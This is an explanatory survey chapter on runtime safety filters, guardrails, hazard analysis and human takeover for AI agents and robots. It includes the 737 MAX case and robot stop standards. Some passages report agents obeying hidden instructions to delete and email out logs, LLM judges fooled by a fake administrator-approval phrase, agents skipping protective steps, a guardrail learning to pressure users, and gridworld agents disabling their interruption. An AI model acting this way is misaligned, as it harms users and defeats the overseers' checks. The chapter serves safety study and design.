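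### Outputs that cause harm later

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue that we can't judge an AI system's output on its own, because the harm depends on what people do next. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl seems harmless, but the child may take a metal one and put it in the microwave. A filter that looks for dangerous text would pass the sentence, while one that considered what the child might do next would change it to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

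Bajcsy and Fisac treat the conversation as a game between the AI system and an imagined user who behaves in the worst way the designer considers plausible. As in a predictive filter, a monitor passes a proposed output only if a fallback policy would still avoid harm afterwards. They state a matching theorem that the filtered system never enters the failure set if the monitor is accurate and approves the starting state, and the user stays within the assumed range of behaviour.

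The failure set in this theorem is the set of situations where the AI system itself judges that harm may have occurred. A system that doesn't recognise some kind of harm could therefore satisfy the theorem while causing that harm. The paper proposes a filter but doesn't provide a working one. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that learned components will allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which means rare disasters would still be possible.

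Some later work filters the text itself. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses control barrier functions to steer a model's output, and *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) adds a minimum distance from the boundary of the safe region. Both methods act during generation, so neither measures what happens when somebody follows the model's advice. Other researchers have tried to filter actions by their consequences.

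### A guardrail trained on outcomes

A guardrail is a component that checks a language model's inputs or outputs. Most guardrails classify text and refuse whatever looks unsafe, but refusing to steer a moving car can cause a crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a better one.

They define failure by what happens in the world. For a car, the margin g is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The guardrail reads a text description z of the situation and learns a value Q for each possible action a:

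Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·g + γ·min{ g, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here g is the margin after the action, z′ is the next description, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Without the discount, Q would be the smallest future margin on the best path, as in the recursion for safe sets.

The discount makes the solution unique. Suppose a car is parked 5 metres from an obstacle. Without the discount, its value V has to satisfy V = min{5, V}, which is true of every number up to 5. Adding the discount leaves 5 as the only solution, so repeated updates converge on it. But the discount also makes distant failures look less serious. If the best available path has margins of 6, 4, 2 and then −1, a crash is certain, yet with γ = 0.9 the value at the start is +0.39, which counts as safe. With γ = 0.99, which Pandya and colleagues used, it is −0.85.

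The same Q provides both the monitor and the recovery policy. If the proposed action has a positive value, the guardrail passes it. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest value. Pandya and colleagues trained the guardrail by reinforcement learning in a simulator, starting from a Llama model with a billion parameters.

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles and can only turn left, turn right or go straight. The recovery policy steered the car for the whole test, using positions and distances that it received as text.

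| Driver | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Guardrail trained on outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The guardrail came within eight percentage points of a filter with perfect information. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because GPT-5 had no training on the task and almost no time to reason.

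The monitor was weaker than the driver. It flagged only 56% of the proposed actions from which the guardrail's own recovery policy would have failed to recover, which were the most important ones to stop.

Pandya and colleagues also applied the guardrail, without retraining it, to Llama models of several sizes, and for each one it gave the highest success rate of the methods they compared. A conventional guardrail, trained to recognise actions that cause an immediate crash, had the lowest failure rate, but only because a refusal ended the simulation, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Combining this guardrail with a good recovery policy hardly improved the success rate, because it reacted too late for the car to steer away. This is a good reason to train the monitor and the recovery policy together.

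The shopping test used only eight starting carts, too few to support much of a conclusion. The agent could remove up to five items from each cart to bring its total below $50. The guardrail succeeded with seven carts. Without the guardrail's training, the same Llama model succeeded with five and GPT-4o with seven.

In a third test, the guardrail advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. The guardrail was given the correct manoeuvre and only had to persuade the driver to carry it out. Success rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with an ordinary driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with one who did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent. With the second driver, the guardrail stressed the danger and put its instructions in capitals. Urgent advice is useful near an obstacle, but the training also teaches the guardrail how to influence people. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that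 others could use such methods to manipulate users.

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests with the models that have since replaced GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The closest evidence on newer models is about guardrails that rely on a language model's predictions.

### Guardrails that ask a language model to predict

Training on outcomes requires a simulator, and few exist for office software. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to predict the consequences of a proposed action. For example, an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running may break other programs that depend on the old version. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must propose a different action. The paper reports safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, and up to 21.4% better task performance than with guardrails that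 don't predict consequences.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of design with four newer models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. The guardrail checked each eligible action and blocked those it predicted to be unsafe. The table shows their results on digital office tasks, scored out of 100.

| Model | Safety, no guardrail | Safety, guardrail | Completion, no guardrail | Completion, guardrail |
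|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four models, but each task used 6.3 times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, however, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for Gemini and fell for the other three.

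Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions given to the Qwen agent. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. A safety score means little without a completion score, because an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. Accurate predictions made little difference to the safety score. When the researchers tried each action in a sandbox first and reported the actual result, the score was 84.7, about the same as with the ordinary predictions.

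### A certificate from ordinary logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) derives its model of the plant from records of past tool calls. Its filter comes with an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm during a task, and the limit applies to any language model placed behind the filter.

The engineer chooses a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether it is in a protected directory. Each combination of answers is one state, so a transcript of any length reduces to one of a finite number of states. Tool calls move the system between these states with fixed but unknown probabilities. One call, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the task.

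Suppose an agent tidies a data store. There are three states: the data are intact, the data are lost, or the agent has stopped. The agent may make up to five calls, and its tools are archive, delete, sync and HALT. For each tool, the engineer lists every state that a call could lead to. Here archive, delete and sync could each leave the data intact or lose them.

Next, the engineer estimates the probabilities from the logs, with an allowance for chance. Before looking at the logs, the engineer must fix how many uses of each call to count. Otherwise the amount of data could depend on the outcomes, for example because an agent stopped using a tool after it caused trouble. With n counted uses, the probability of the worst outcomes could be higher than the logs suggest by up to

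√( ln((2^m − 2)·R/δ) / (2n) )

where m is the number of listed outcomes, R is the number of combinations of state and call with an uncertain result, and δ is the accepted probability that the logs are misleading. In the example m = 2, R = 3 and δ = 0.05.

| Call | Counted uses | Data lost in the logs | Allowance | Worst-case risk per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| archive | 40,000 | 0.1% | 0.77 points | 0.87% |
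| delete | 400 | 1% | 7.7 points | 8.7% |
| sync | None available | Unknown | Everything | 100% |

The filter then assumes that the controller always chooses the most dangerous permitted call. If the filter permits all three calls, the risk is 100%, because the controller could call sync. If it forbids sync, the worst case is that the controller calls delete every time. The risk is then 8.7% with one call left, 8.7% + 91.3% × 8.7% = 16.7% with two left, and 36.7% with five left. If the filter also forbids delete, the risk with five calls left is 4.3%, which would be within a 5% risk budget.

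This calculation is Bellman's recursion with the worst permitted call in place of the best one and the worst probabilities consistent with the logs in place of the true ones. The result is an upper bound on the risk for any controller that executes only permitted calls, so a new model can replace the old one without another calculation. If archiving actually loses data 0.1% of the time, the true risk over five calls is 0.5%, which is below this cautious bound.

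The earlier method *ProbGuard* (2025) also learns a Markov chain from logs, but its chain describes the agent's own behaviour, so changing the agent requires new data. Work of this kind is rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, includes only one study of probabilistic safety, *ProbGuard*.

### The four experiments

The first experiment used a seven-by-seven grid in which an agent had to reach the opposite corner without entering a forbidden block in the middle. Its moves went wrong with probability 0.16. Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities but gave the method only logs. With 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 10%, the method produced a filter with a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. A hostile controller entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs.

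The filter forbade about half of all possible moves in the grid. Fixing the sample sizes in advance prevented the method from using all the data. If it could have used all the data, the filter would have forbidden about a quarter of the moves.

The second experiment used 100 newly drawn sets of logs at each of two sizes, with one filter built from each set. The true risk was below both the certified risk and the budget for every filter.

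The third experiment used a simulated file system in which the agent had to obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change to a protected directory. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did anything harmful. A method that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and a hostile controller then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. A filter that forbade every call with fewer than ten recorded uses was safe but blocked 80.2% of the combinations of state and call. The new filter was also safe and blocked 4.2%.

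Baheri and Wei then put language models behind the same filter. They used three Qwen2.5 models, each at two randomness settings, and the scripted agent. Each of these seven controllers ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

| Controller (Qwen2.5 with randomness off) | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
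|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended in harm, which puts the average rate of harm below 0.29% and each controller's rate below 2%, with 95% confidence. Without the filter, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The filter stopped it by blocking only the deletions. The middle-sized model did better with the filter because, without it, the model changed permissions before requesting confirmation. When the filter blocked that call and queried the model again, the model requested the confirmation.

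These are small models from 2024 in a sandbox that the researchers designed themselves. The theorem doesn't depend on the model, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a way to cause harm that the engineer left out of the states and tools.

The fourth experiment tested whether the predicates captured enough information for the current state and call to determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of earlier states. Baheri and Wei found no significant dependence on the previous state in either environment. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, the test detected such a dependence in 4 of 7 cases.

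### Whether the assumptions hold

The certified risk assumes that the predicates capture all that matters. The fourth experiment can show that a set of predicates is inadequate, but it can't confirm that a set is adequate. Baheri and Wei prove a bound on the error when the assumption fails. If η is the largest total absolute difference that hidden history makes to the next-state probabilities, the certified risk rises by at most Tη/2 over T calls. In the file system, the largest measured difference was 0.08, which could add up to 40 percentage points over ten calls. Chance alone could have produced a difference of 0.20, so the measured difference may be only noise. But to guarantee an increase below one percentage point over ten calls, η would have to be below 0.002, and the test is far too coarse to establish that.

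Predicates can also fail to detect that an agent has skipped a step. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) finds that when a protective service fails, agents may resume the task without the protection. For example, if a tool that removes private details from a report is down, the agent may send the report anyway. A filter with no predicate for whether the details were removed would treat this as an ordinary email. The paper's remedy, ARGUS, carries protection requirements over into the new plan and checks them again before the sensitive step. It prevented every loss of protection observed in the tests.

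Deciding whether a report contains private details may require another language model, and an attacker can try to fool that model. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested 11 models used as judges by adding to the text they saw a short phrase that claimed an administrator's approval. For 8 of them, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

**Every possible outcome is on the list.** In the data store example, suppose the engineer believes that sync can only leave the data intact and lists no other outcome. The method then has nothing to estimate, so it assigns sync a risk of zero even though the logs contain no use of it, and the filter permits the call. The certificate still shows about 4%. If sync actually overwrites the data with an old copy, the first agent that calls it is certain to lose the data. More logs of archive and delete would not reveal the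 mistake.

The lists of possible outcomes were probably important in the file-system experiment too. The certified risk there was 0.00, which leaves almost no room for a statistical allowance, so the guarantee must have come mainly from the engineer's knowledge of which calls could lead to harm, and much less from the measured frequencies. An engineer who is unsure can always safely list every state as a possible outcome of every call, but this makes more calls look dangerous, and in the grid it roughly doubled the allowance.

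The present proof assumes that stopping is always safe. This is reasonable for an agent that reads and writes files, if a person is available to take over. It is less reasonable for an agent that is halfway through moving a database, or that has bought shares and not yet sold others to pay for them. A car in traffic also needs a better fallback than stopping. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system, first searches for a recovery manoeuvre that passes its checks and brakes conservatively only if it finds none. For software, an engineer could treat a half-finished operation as a separate state from which HALT may lead to harm, but this would violate the proof's assumption.

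**Old logs describe the plant only if the environment responds the same way to every agent.** A file system deletes a file the same way for every caller, but people can respond differently to different agents. In the experiment, each request for confirmation succeeded with probability 0.5. If a human gives the confirmation, a more persuasive model may get it more often, so the old logs would no longer give the right probability. Websites that treat automated visitors differently and attackers who adapt their instructions to a particular model cause the same problem.

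Ray proves that a filter that has to decide before each call can enforce only rules whose violation is visible at some definite step. It can enforce "Never pay more than $500 a day", for example, but not "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to allow or block the payment before any confirmation could arrive, and it can't reverse the payment afterwards.

### The effect on completed tasks

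Agents respond to being blocked, so their behaviour without a filter doesn't show how well a filter will work. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until a filter blocks their first action. One then stops safely, and the other proposes a new violation. Baheri and Wei's certificate covers both because it accounts for the worst sequence of permitted calls. Filters without such a guarantee need to be tested together with the running agent.

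Ray tested safety filters in 949 episodes, with a small language model as the agent and another as the judge. The stricter filter reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of episodes, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient filter blocked 12% of calls and left task success at 24.3%, but the drop in successful attacks, to 3.2%, was not significant. On 389 matched tasks, the lenient filter prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was in use.

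Exact rules can interfere much less with an agent's tasks, where someone can write them. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On a benchmark for tool-using agents, five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the filter and none with it. When the filter returned the violated rule and a hint, task success did not change significantly. This feedback worked better than a bare refusal for four of the five models, which is consistent with how the mid-sized Qwen2.5 model recovered after a blocked call.

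The outcome-trained guardrail and the certificate suit different plants.

| | Pandya and colleagues | Baheri and Wei |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer needs | A simulator that reports outcomes, and a measurable margin | Predicates, lists of possible outcomes, and logs of normal operation |
| Computation | 66 to 150 hours of training on one graphics card per task | A few seconds per filter in the experiments |
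| Guarantee | None | A limit on the probability of harm for any controller, at a chosen confidence, if the assumptions hold |
| Response to a dangerous proposal | Substitutes a recovery action | Blocks it and asks again, then halts after repeated refusals |
| Completed tasks | More in the tests where it guarded another driver | From no change to a rise of 35 percentage points in the results above |

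The certificate is the better starting point for an agent that edits files or issues refunds, because the tools are few, the operator already keeps logs, and a person can usually take over. A car or drone has no safe HALT, so its designer needs a recovery policy, and good simulators exist for these machines. It is less clear which approach suits a shopping or negotiating agent, because other people's reactions are part of its plant, and neither a simulator nor old logs will reproduce those reliably.

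## Hazard analysis and human takeover

A safety filter prevents only the failures that its designer has defined. The failure was hitting the wall for the car and losing data for the data store, but most machines first need a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong.

The older methods examine how parts fail. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out what happens if each component breaks. In fault tree analysis, they work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the failures are independent, engineers can multiply their probabilities. For example, two pumps that each fail on one day in 1,000 will fail together on about one day in a million.

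These methods find little when every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was designed to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which engineers had expected but left out of the software requirements, so the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. The braking logic on Lufthansa flight 2904 also met its specification.

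Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such cases. STPA treats safety as a control problem in which accidents happen because controllers, human or automatic, fail to keep the plant within certain limits.

### STPA on one robot command

Suppose a robot arm hands 10 kg crates to a warehouse worker. The engineer first lists the unacceptable losses, such as an injury to the worker, and then the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst case. "A crate is in the air with nothing supporting it" is a hazard. "The gripper breaks" is one possible cause, and listing it as the hazard would make other causes easier to overlook. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against describing hazards as "unsafe", since the list is supposed to define that word. The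 engineer then turns each hazard into a constraint, in this case that something must support the crate whenever it is in the air.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Here the worker requests a crate, the controller commands the arm and gripper, and a force sensor in the wrist measures the weight the gripper carries. The diagram can include people and organisations, so the manager who sets the hourly target for crates belongs in it too.

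Next, the engineer takes each command and looks for four kinds of fault. The table does this for "open the gripper".

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The worker takes hold of the crate, but the gripper stays closed and the arm drags the worker along |
| Given when it should not be | The gripper opens while nobody is holding the crate |
| Wrong time or order | The gripper opens when the worker has only one hand on the crate |
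| Stopped too soon or held too long | The gripper stops half-open, and the crate catches on it and tips |

Every entry has to include the circumstances. A command that was dangerous in all circumstances would not be in the design.

The last step is to look for causes. Suppose the controller opens the gripper when the wrist sensor reads less than 20 newtons (N). The crate weighs about 98 N, so a reading that low should mean the worker has taken about 80% of the weight. But if the arm brushes the crate against a shelf, the shelf can take the weight instead. The gripper then opens and the crate slides off onto the worker's feet, although no part has failed. The fault is in what STPA calls the controller's process model, its picture of the plant's state. The engineer also looks for correct commands that the plant doesn't carry out. For instance, a gripper that relies on compressed air to stay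 shut will open if the hose leaks.

The analysis gives the engineer a better rule for a safety filter. The filter should let the gripper open only if the sensor reads below 20 N and the worker is pressing a switch on each side of the crate. In the terms used for language-model agents, the engineer has found a missing predicate.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They teach the method, and the evidence they cite for this strong claim is presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. STPA produces no probabilities, so engineers can rank its results by how bad the losses would be but not by how likely they are.

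### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added a controller called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

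The US National Transportation Safety Board describes two crashes in which that sensor was wrong in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots reversed this with the trim switches on their control wheels, and five seconds later MCAS did it again. After a short period with the flaps out, MCAS repeated the command more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, one sensor read 59 degrees higher than the other, and 157 people died.

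Boeing limited each MCAS command to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, but MCAS reset whenever the pilots used the trim switches and could then issue another full command. Suppose the stabilizer has 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel left and the pilots reverse only 2 of every 2.5 degrees. After four rounds the stabilizer is 2 degrees further nose-down than at the start, and the fifth command drives it to its stop. If the pilots did not touch the trim switches, MCAS would issue only one command, so a partial correction could be worse than none.

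The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this while MCAS was active. Pilots had trained for a runaway stabilizer, which moves continuously, but this one stopped when they trimmed and then started again. The false reading also triggered a stall warning and alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew facing the same fault took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

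In its safety analysis, Boeing classified the effect of an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as "major", the second-mildest of four categories, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. A "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. By the time of the Lion Air crash, the MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours with two sensors per aircraft, so there had been one failure in about a million sensor-hours. One failure is weak evidence for a rate, but at that rate a single sensor would meet the "major" limit by a factor of ten and exceed the "hazardous" limit by the same factor. The decision to use one sensor therefore depended mostly on the assumption about the pilots.

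Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots had none of the other warnings it would have triggered. The NTSB found that the crews on the two accident flights and on the earlier Lion Air flight all responded differently, and that none responded as assumed. An international panel of regulators concluded that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents, Reuters reported in October 2019. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor.

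STPA's questions lead to the same gaps. An analyst who asks when a nose-down command would be wrong has to describe the circumstances, and a broken sensor is an obvious one. The analysis then includes the failure's other effects in the cockpit. The question about timing covers a new command five seconds after the pilots have reversed the last one. But this is easy to write after two crashes, and an analyst who shared Boeing's view of pilots might have missed the gaps too.

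### STPA on AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied STPA to systems built on language models. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In its example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment, and the agent moves a work meeting and tells a colleague why. The paper turns this hazard into a rule that an event's details must not reach people who aren't attending it. A second rule requires the agent to email every attendee after each change.

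They then modelled the agent, its tools and the rules in Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This check is more rigorous than those in most such studies, but it tests a model, not running software. It would also miss a leak that needed a longer sequence or began with a private event wrongly labelled as public.

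*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to study a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One fault it identifies is a shutdown command that comes after the agent has done harm, because the warning is waiting in a queue or the decision takes too long. The paper mentions a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

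Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With the first, which checks whether a plan is complete, they found four control actions with no named owner, including pausing or restricting a model. The public documents named somebody who could expand a deployment but nobody who could reduce it. With the second, they looked for safeguards that weaken through ordinary work. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may end up checking the explanation instead of the code. They say they have not confirmed any of these problems in a real company, where the missing owners may exist without appearing in public documents.

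*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of possible causes for analysts to work through. The researchers tried the table on one hypothetical system, an agent that monitors chats for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to use. The study does not yet cover groups of agents or systems that modify themselves.

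Other researchers use language models to do the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through the fault checklist. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people familiar with STPA judged 49 of 50 machine-written accident scenarios correct and useful. The prompts included worked examples from the handbook, which made the task easier. More importantly, the test can't show which scenarios the model left out.

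In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a tool of this kind and derived 29 principles for it, such as logging every call to the model. Adding 21 of the principles to the tool's instructions raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 test prompts that they had not used to write the principles. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. They also report that the tool's apparent jump to full coverage of its own hazards in an earlier test disappeared when they repeated the test with randomness controlled.

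### Taking over and handing back

A person who takes over from a controller gets the plant in whatever state the controller left it. The Ethiopian pilots apparently used the right switches to cut off the electric trim soon after the second MCAS command. But the stabilizer was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim was on again, and MCAS issued another command. A designer who relies on human takeover has to check, as with any backup controller, that a person can manage the plant from every state in which the controller might hand it over.

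Handing control back to the controller causes a different problem, a sudden jump in force. The cruise control from the classical section has a proportional gain of 450, an integral gain of 62.5 and a target of 20 m/s. On a level road at that speed, its integral term supplies 1000 N. The driver then takes over and slows to 15 m/s, which needs 750 N. If the controller keeps adding up the error of 5 m/s, its integral term grows by 312.5 N every second, which is another case of integral windup. Freezing the integral term at 1000 N is better, but the proportional term still adds 450 × 5 = 2250 N when the controller resumes. The total of 3250 N exceeds the engine's limit, so the force jumps from 750 N to the maximum of 1400 N.

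Bumpless transfer avoids the jump by making the controller's internal state follow the manual input. While the driver is in charge, the controller keeps setting

integral term = manual force − 450 × error

which here is 750 − 2250 = −1500 N. When it resumes, it asks for exactly the 750 N that the driver was using, and the speed then rises smoothly to 20 m/s without overshooting. A Kalman filter likewise has to use the input that the person actually applied, or its predictions will be wrong. MCAS used the pilots' input only to restart its own cycle, and did not count how far it had already moved the stabilizer.

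### Safe interruptibility

A controller that learns from experience also learns from interruptions. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called a learner safely interruptible if the policy it learns under interruption still approaches the one that would be best without interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

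A delivery robot, for example, might have to choose between two corridors. It earns a reward of 6 for taking the long one. At the entrance to the short one, it earns 10 if it goes on and nothing if it turns back. Half the time, a supervisor takes over at that entrance and turns the robot back.

Two standard learning algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, assign different values to the short corridor. Sarsa uses the action that the robot takes next, even when the supervisor imposes it. It therefore treats the supervisor's interventions as part of the environment, arrives at an average of 5, and learns to take the long corridor. Q-learning uses the best available next action, so it arrives at 10 and keeps choosing the short corridor. This makes Q-learning safely interruptible, unlike Sarsa. Policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible either, because they reinforce whatever worked well in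 the interrupted runs. Sometimes a simple change fixes this, such as having Sarsa use the action that the robot would have chosen itself.

Q-learning has this property only if the robot keeps trying every action often enough, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. If the supervisor always turned the robot back, starting from its first attempt, the robot would never learn the value of the short corridor. The theory therefore allows the probability of interruption to approach 1, but only gradually.

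The result also depends on how the supervisor interrupts. If the supervisor closes a gate instead of overriding the robot's action, the action "go on" earns no reward half the time, and Q-learning also learns to avoid the short corridor. One of the gridworlds contains a button that disables the interruption, and an agent that loses reward when frozen in place can gain by pressing it. Safe interruptibility only stops a learner from drawing the wrong lesson from being overridden; it does not give the learner a reason to accept correction, which uncertainty about the objective can do.

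Bumpless transfer and safe interruptibility thus treat human input in opposite ways, and a robot that learns while operating needs both. For bumpless transfer, the controller has to include what the person did in its estimate of the present situation, but for safe interruptibility, it should not count the interruption against an action when estimating whether that action is worthwhile.

### When switching off is dangerous

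Switching a machine off is the simplest way for a person to intervene, but it can be unsafe. If motors alone hold up a robot arm, cutting the power drops the arm and its load. Designers therefore fit spring-loaded brakes that need electricity to release, so a power cut locks the joints. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to engage, a load in free fall drops about 5 cm (½ × 9.8 × 0.1² m) in that time. The gripper needs similar protection so that it doesn't release the load. Locked brakes can also keep a person trapped if the arm has pinned them against a wall.

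A walking robot falls over without power, so it has to bring itself to a stop first. Treat it as a mass at height h on a stiff, weightless leg. To come to rest from a speed v, it must put its foot ahead of its centre of mass by

v × √(h/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s with its mass 0.8 metres up, that is about 0.29 metres. Even after that step it still needs power, because standing also takes active control.

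A safe state is one in which the machine can remain without further control, or with only a controller that engineers trust. Which state is safe depends on what the machine is doing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that factories define approved exit states for their robots, because stopping halfway through an action can create risks. Gill-Lakhowal also suggests testing these states by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with the approved plan.

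### Robot safety standards

The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping.

| Category | What happens | Arm with spring brakes | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Brakes lock the joints | Falls |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then power goes off | Stops smoothly, then locks | Must sit or lie down first |
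| 2 | Controlled stop, power stays on | Motors hold the position | Can stand and balance |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and resetting it must not restart the machine. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots (current edition 2025), requires an emergency stop and a separate protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain can trigger when somebody comes too close. A loss of power must not create a hazard, for example by releasing a load, and there must be a way to move the arm without drive power to free a trapped person. For manual operation near the robot, the standard limits the robot's speed to 250 millimetres per second and requires a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if the operator lets go or clenches a hand in panic.

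These rules suit an arm bolted to the floor better than a humanoid. A humanoid that stops but stays standing under power has made a category 2 stop, which does not count as an emergency stop, so it has to reach a resting posture before the power goes off. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were lagging behind the technology. Even with a suitable standard, a humanoid's emergency stop will depend on its sensors, motors and balance controller, and a fault in any of these may be the reason for the stop.
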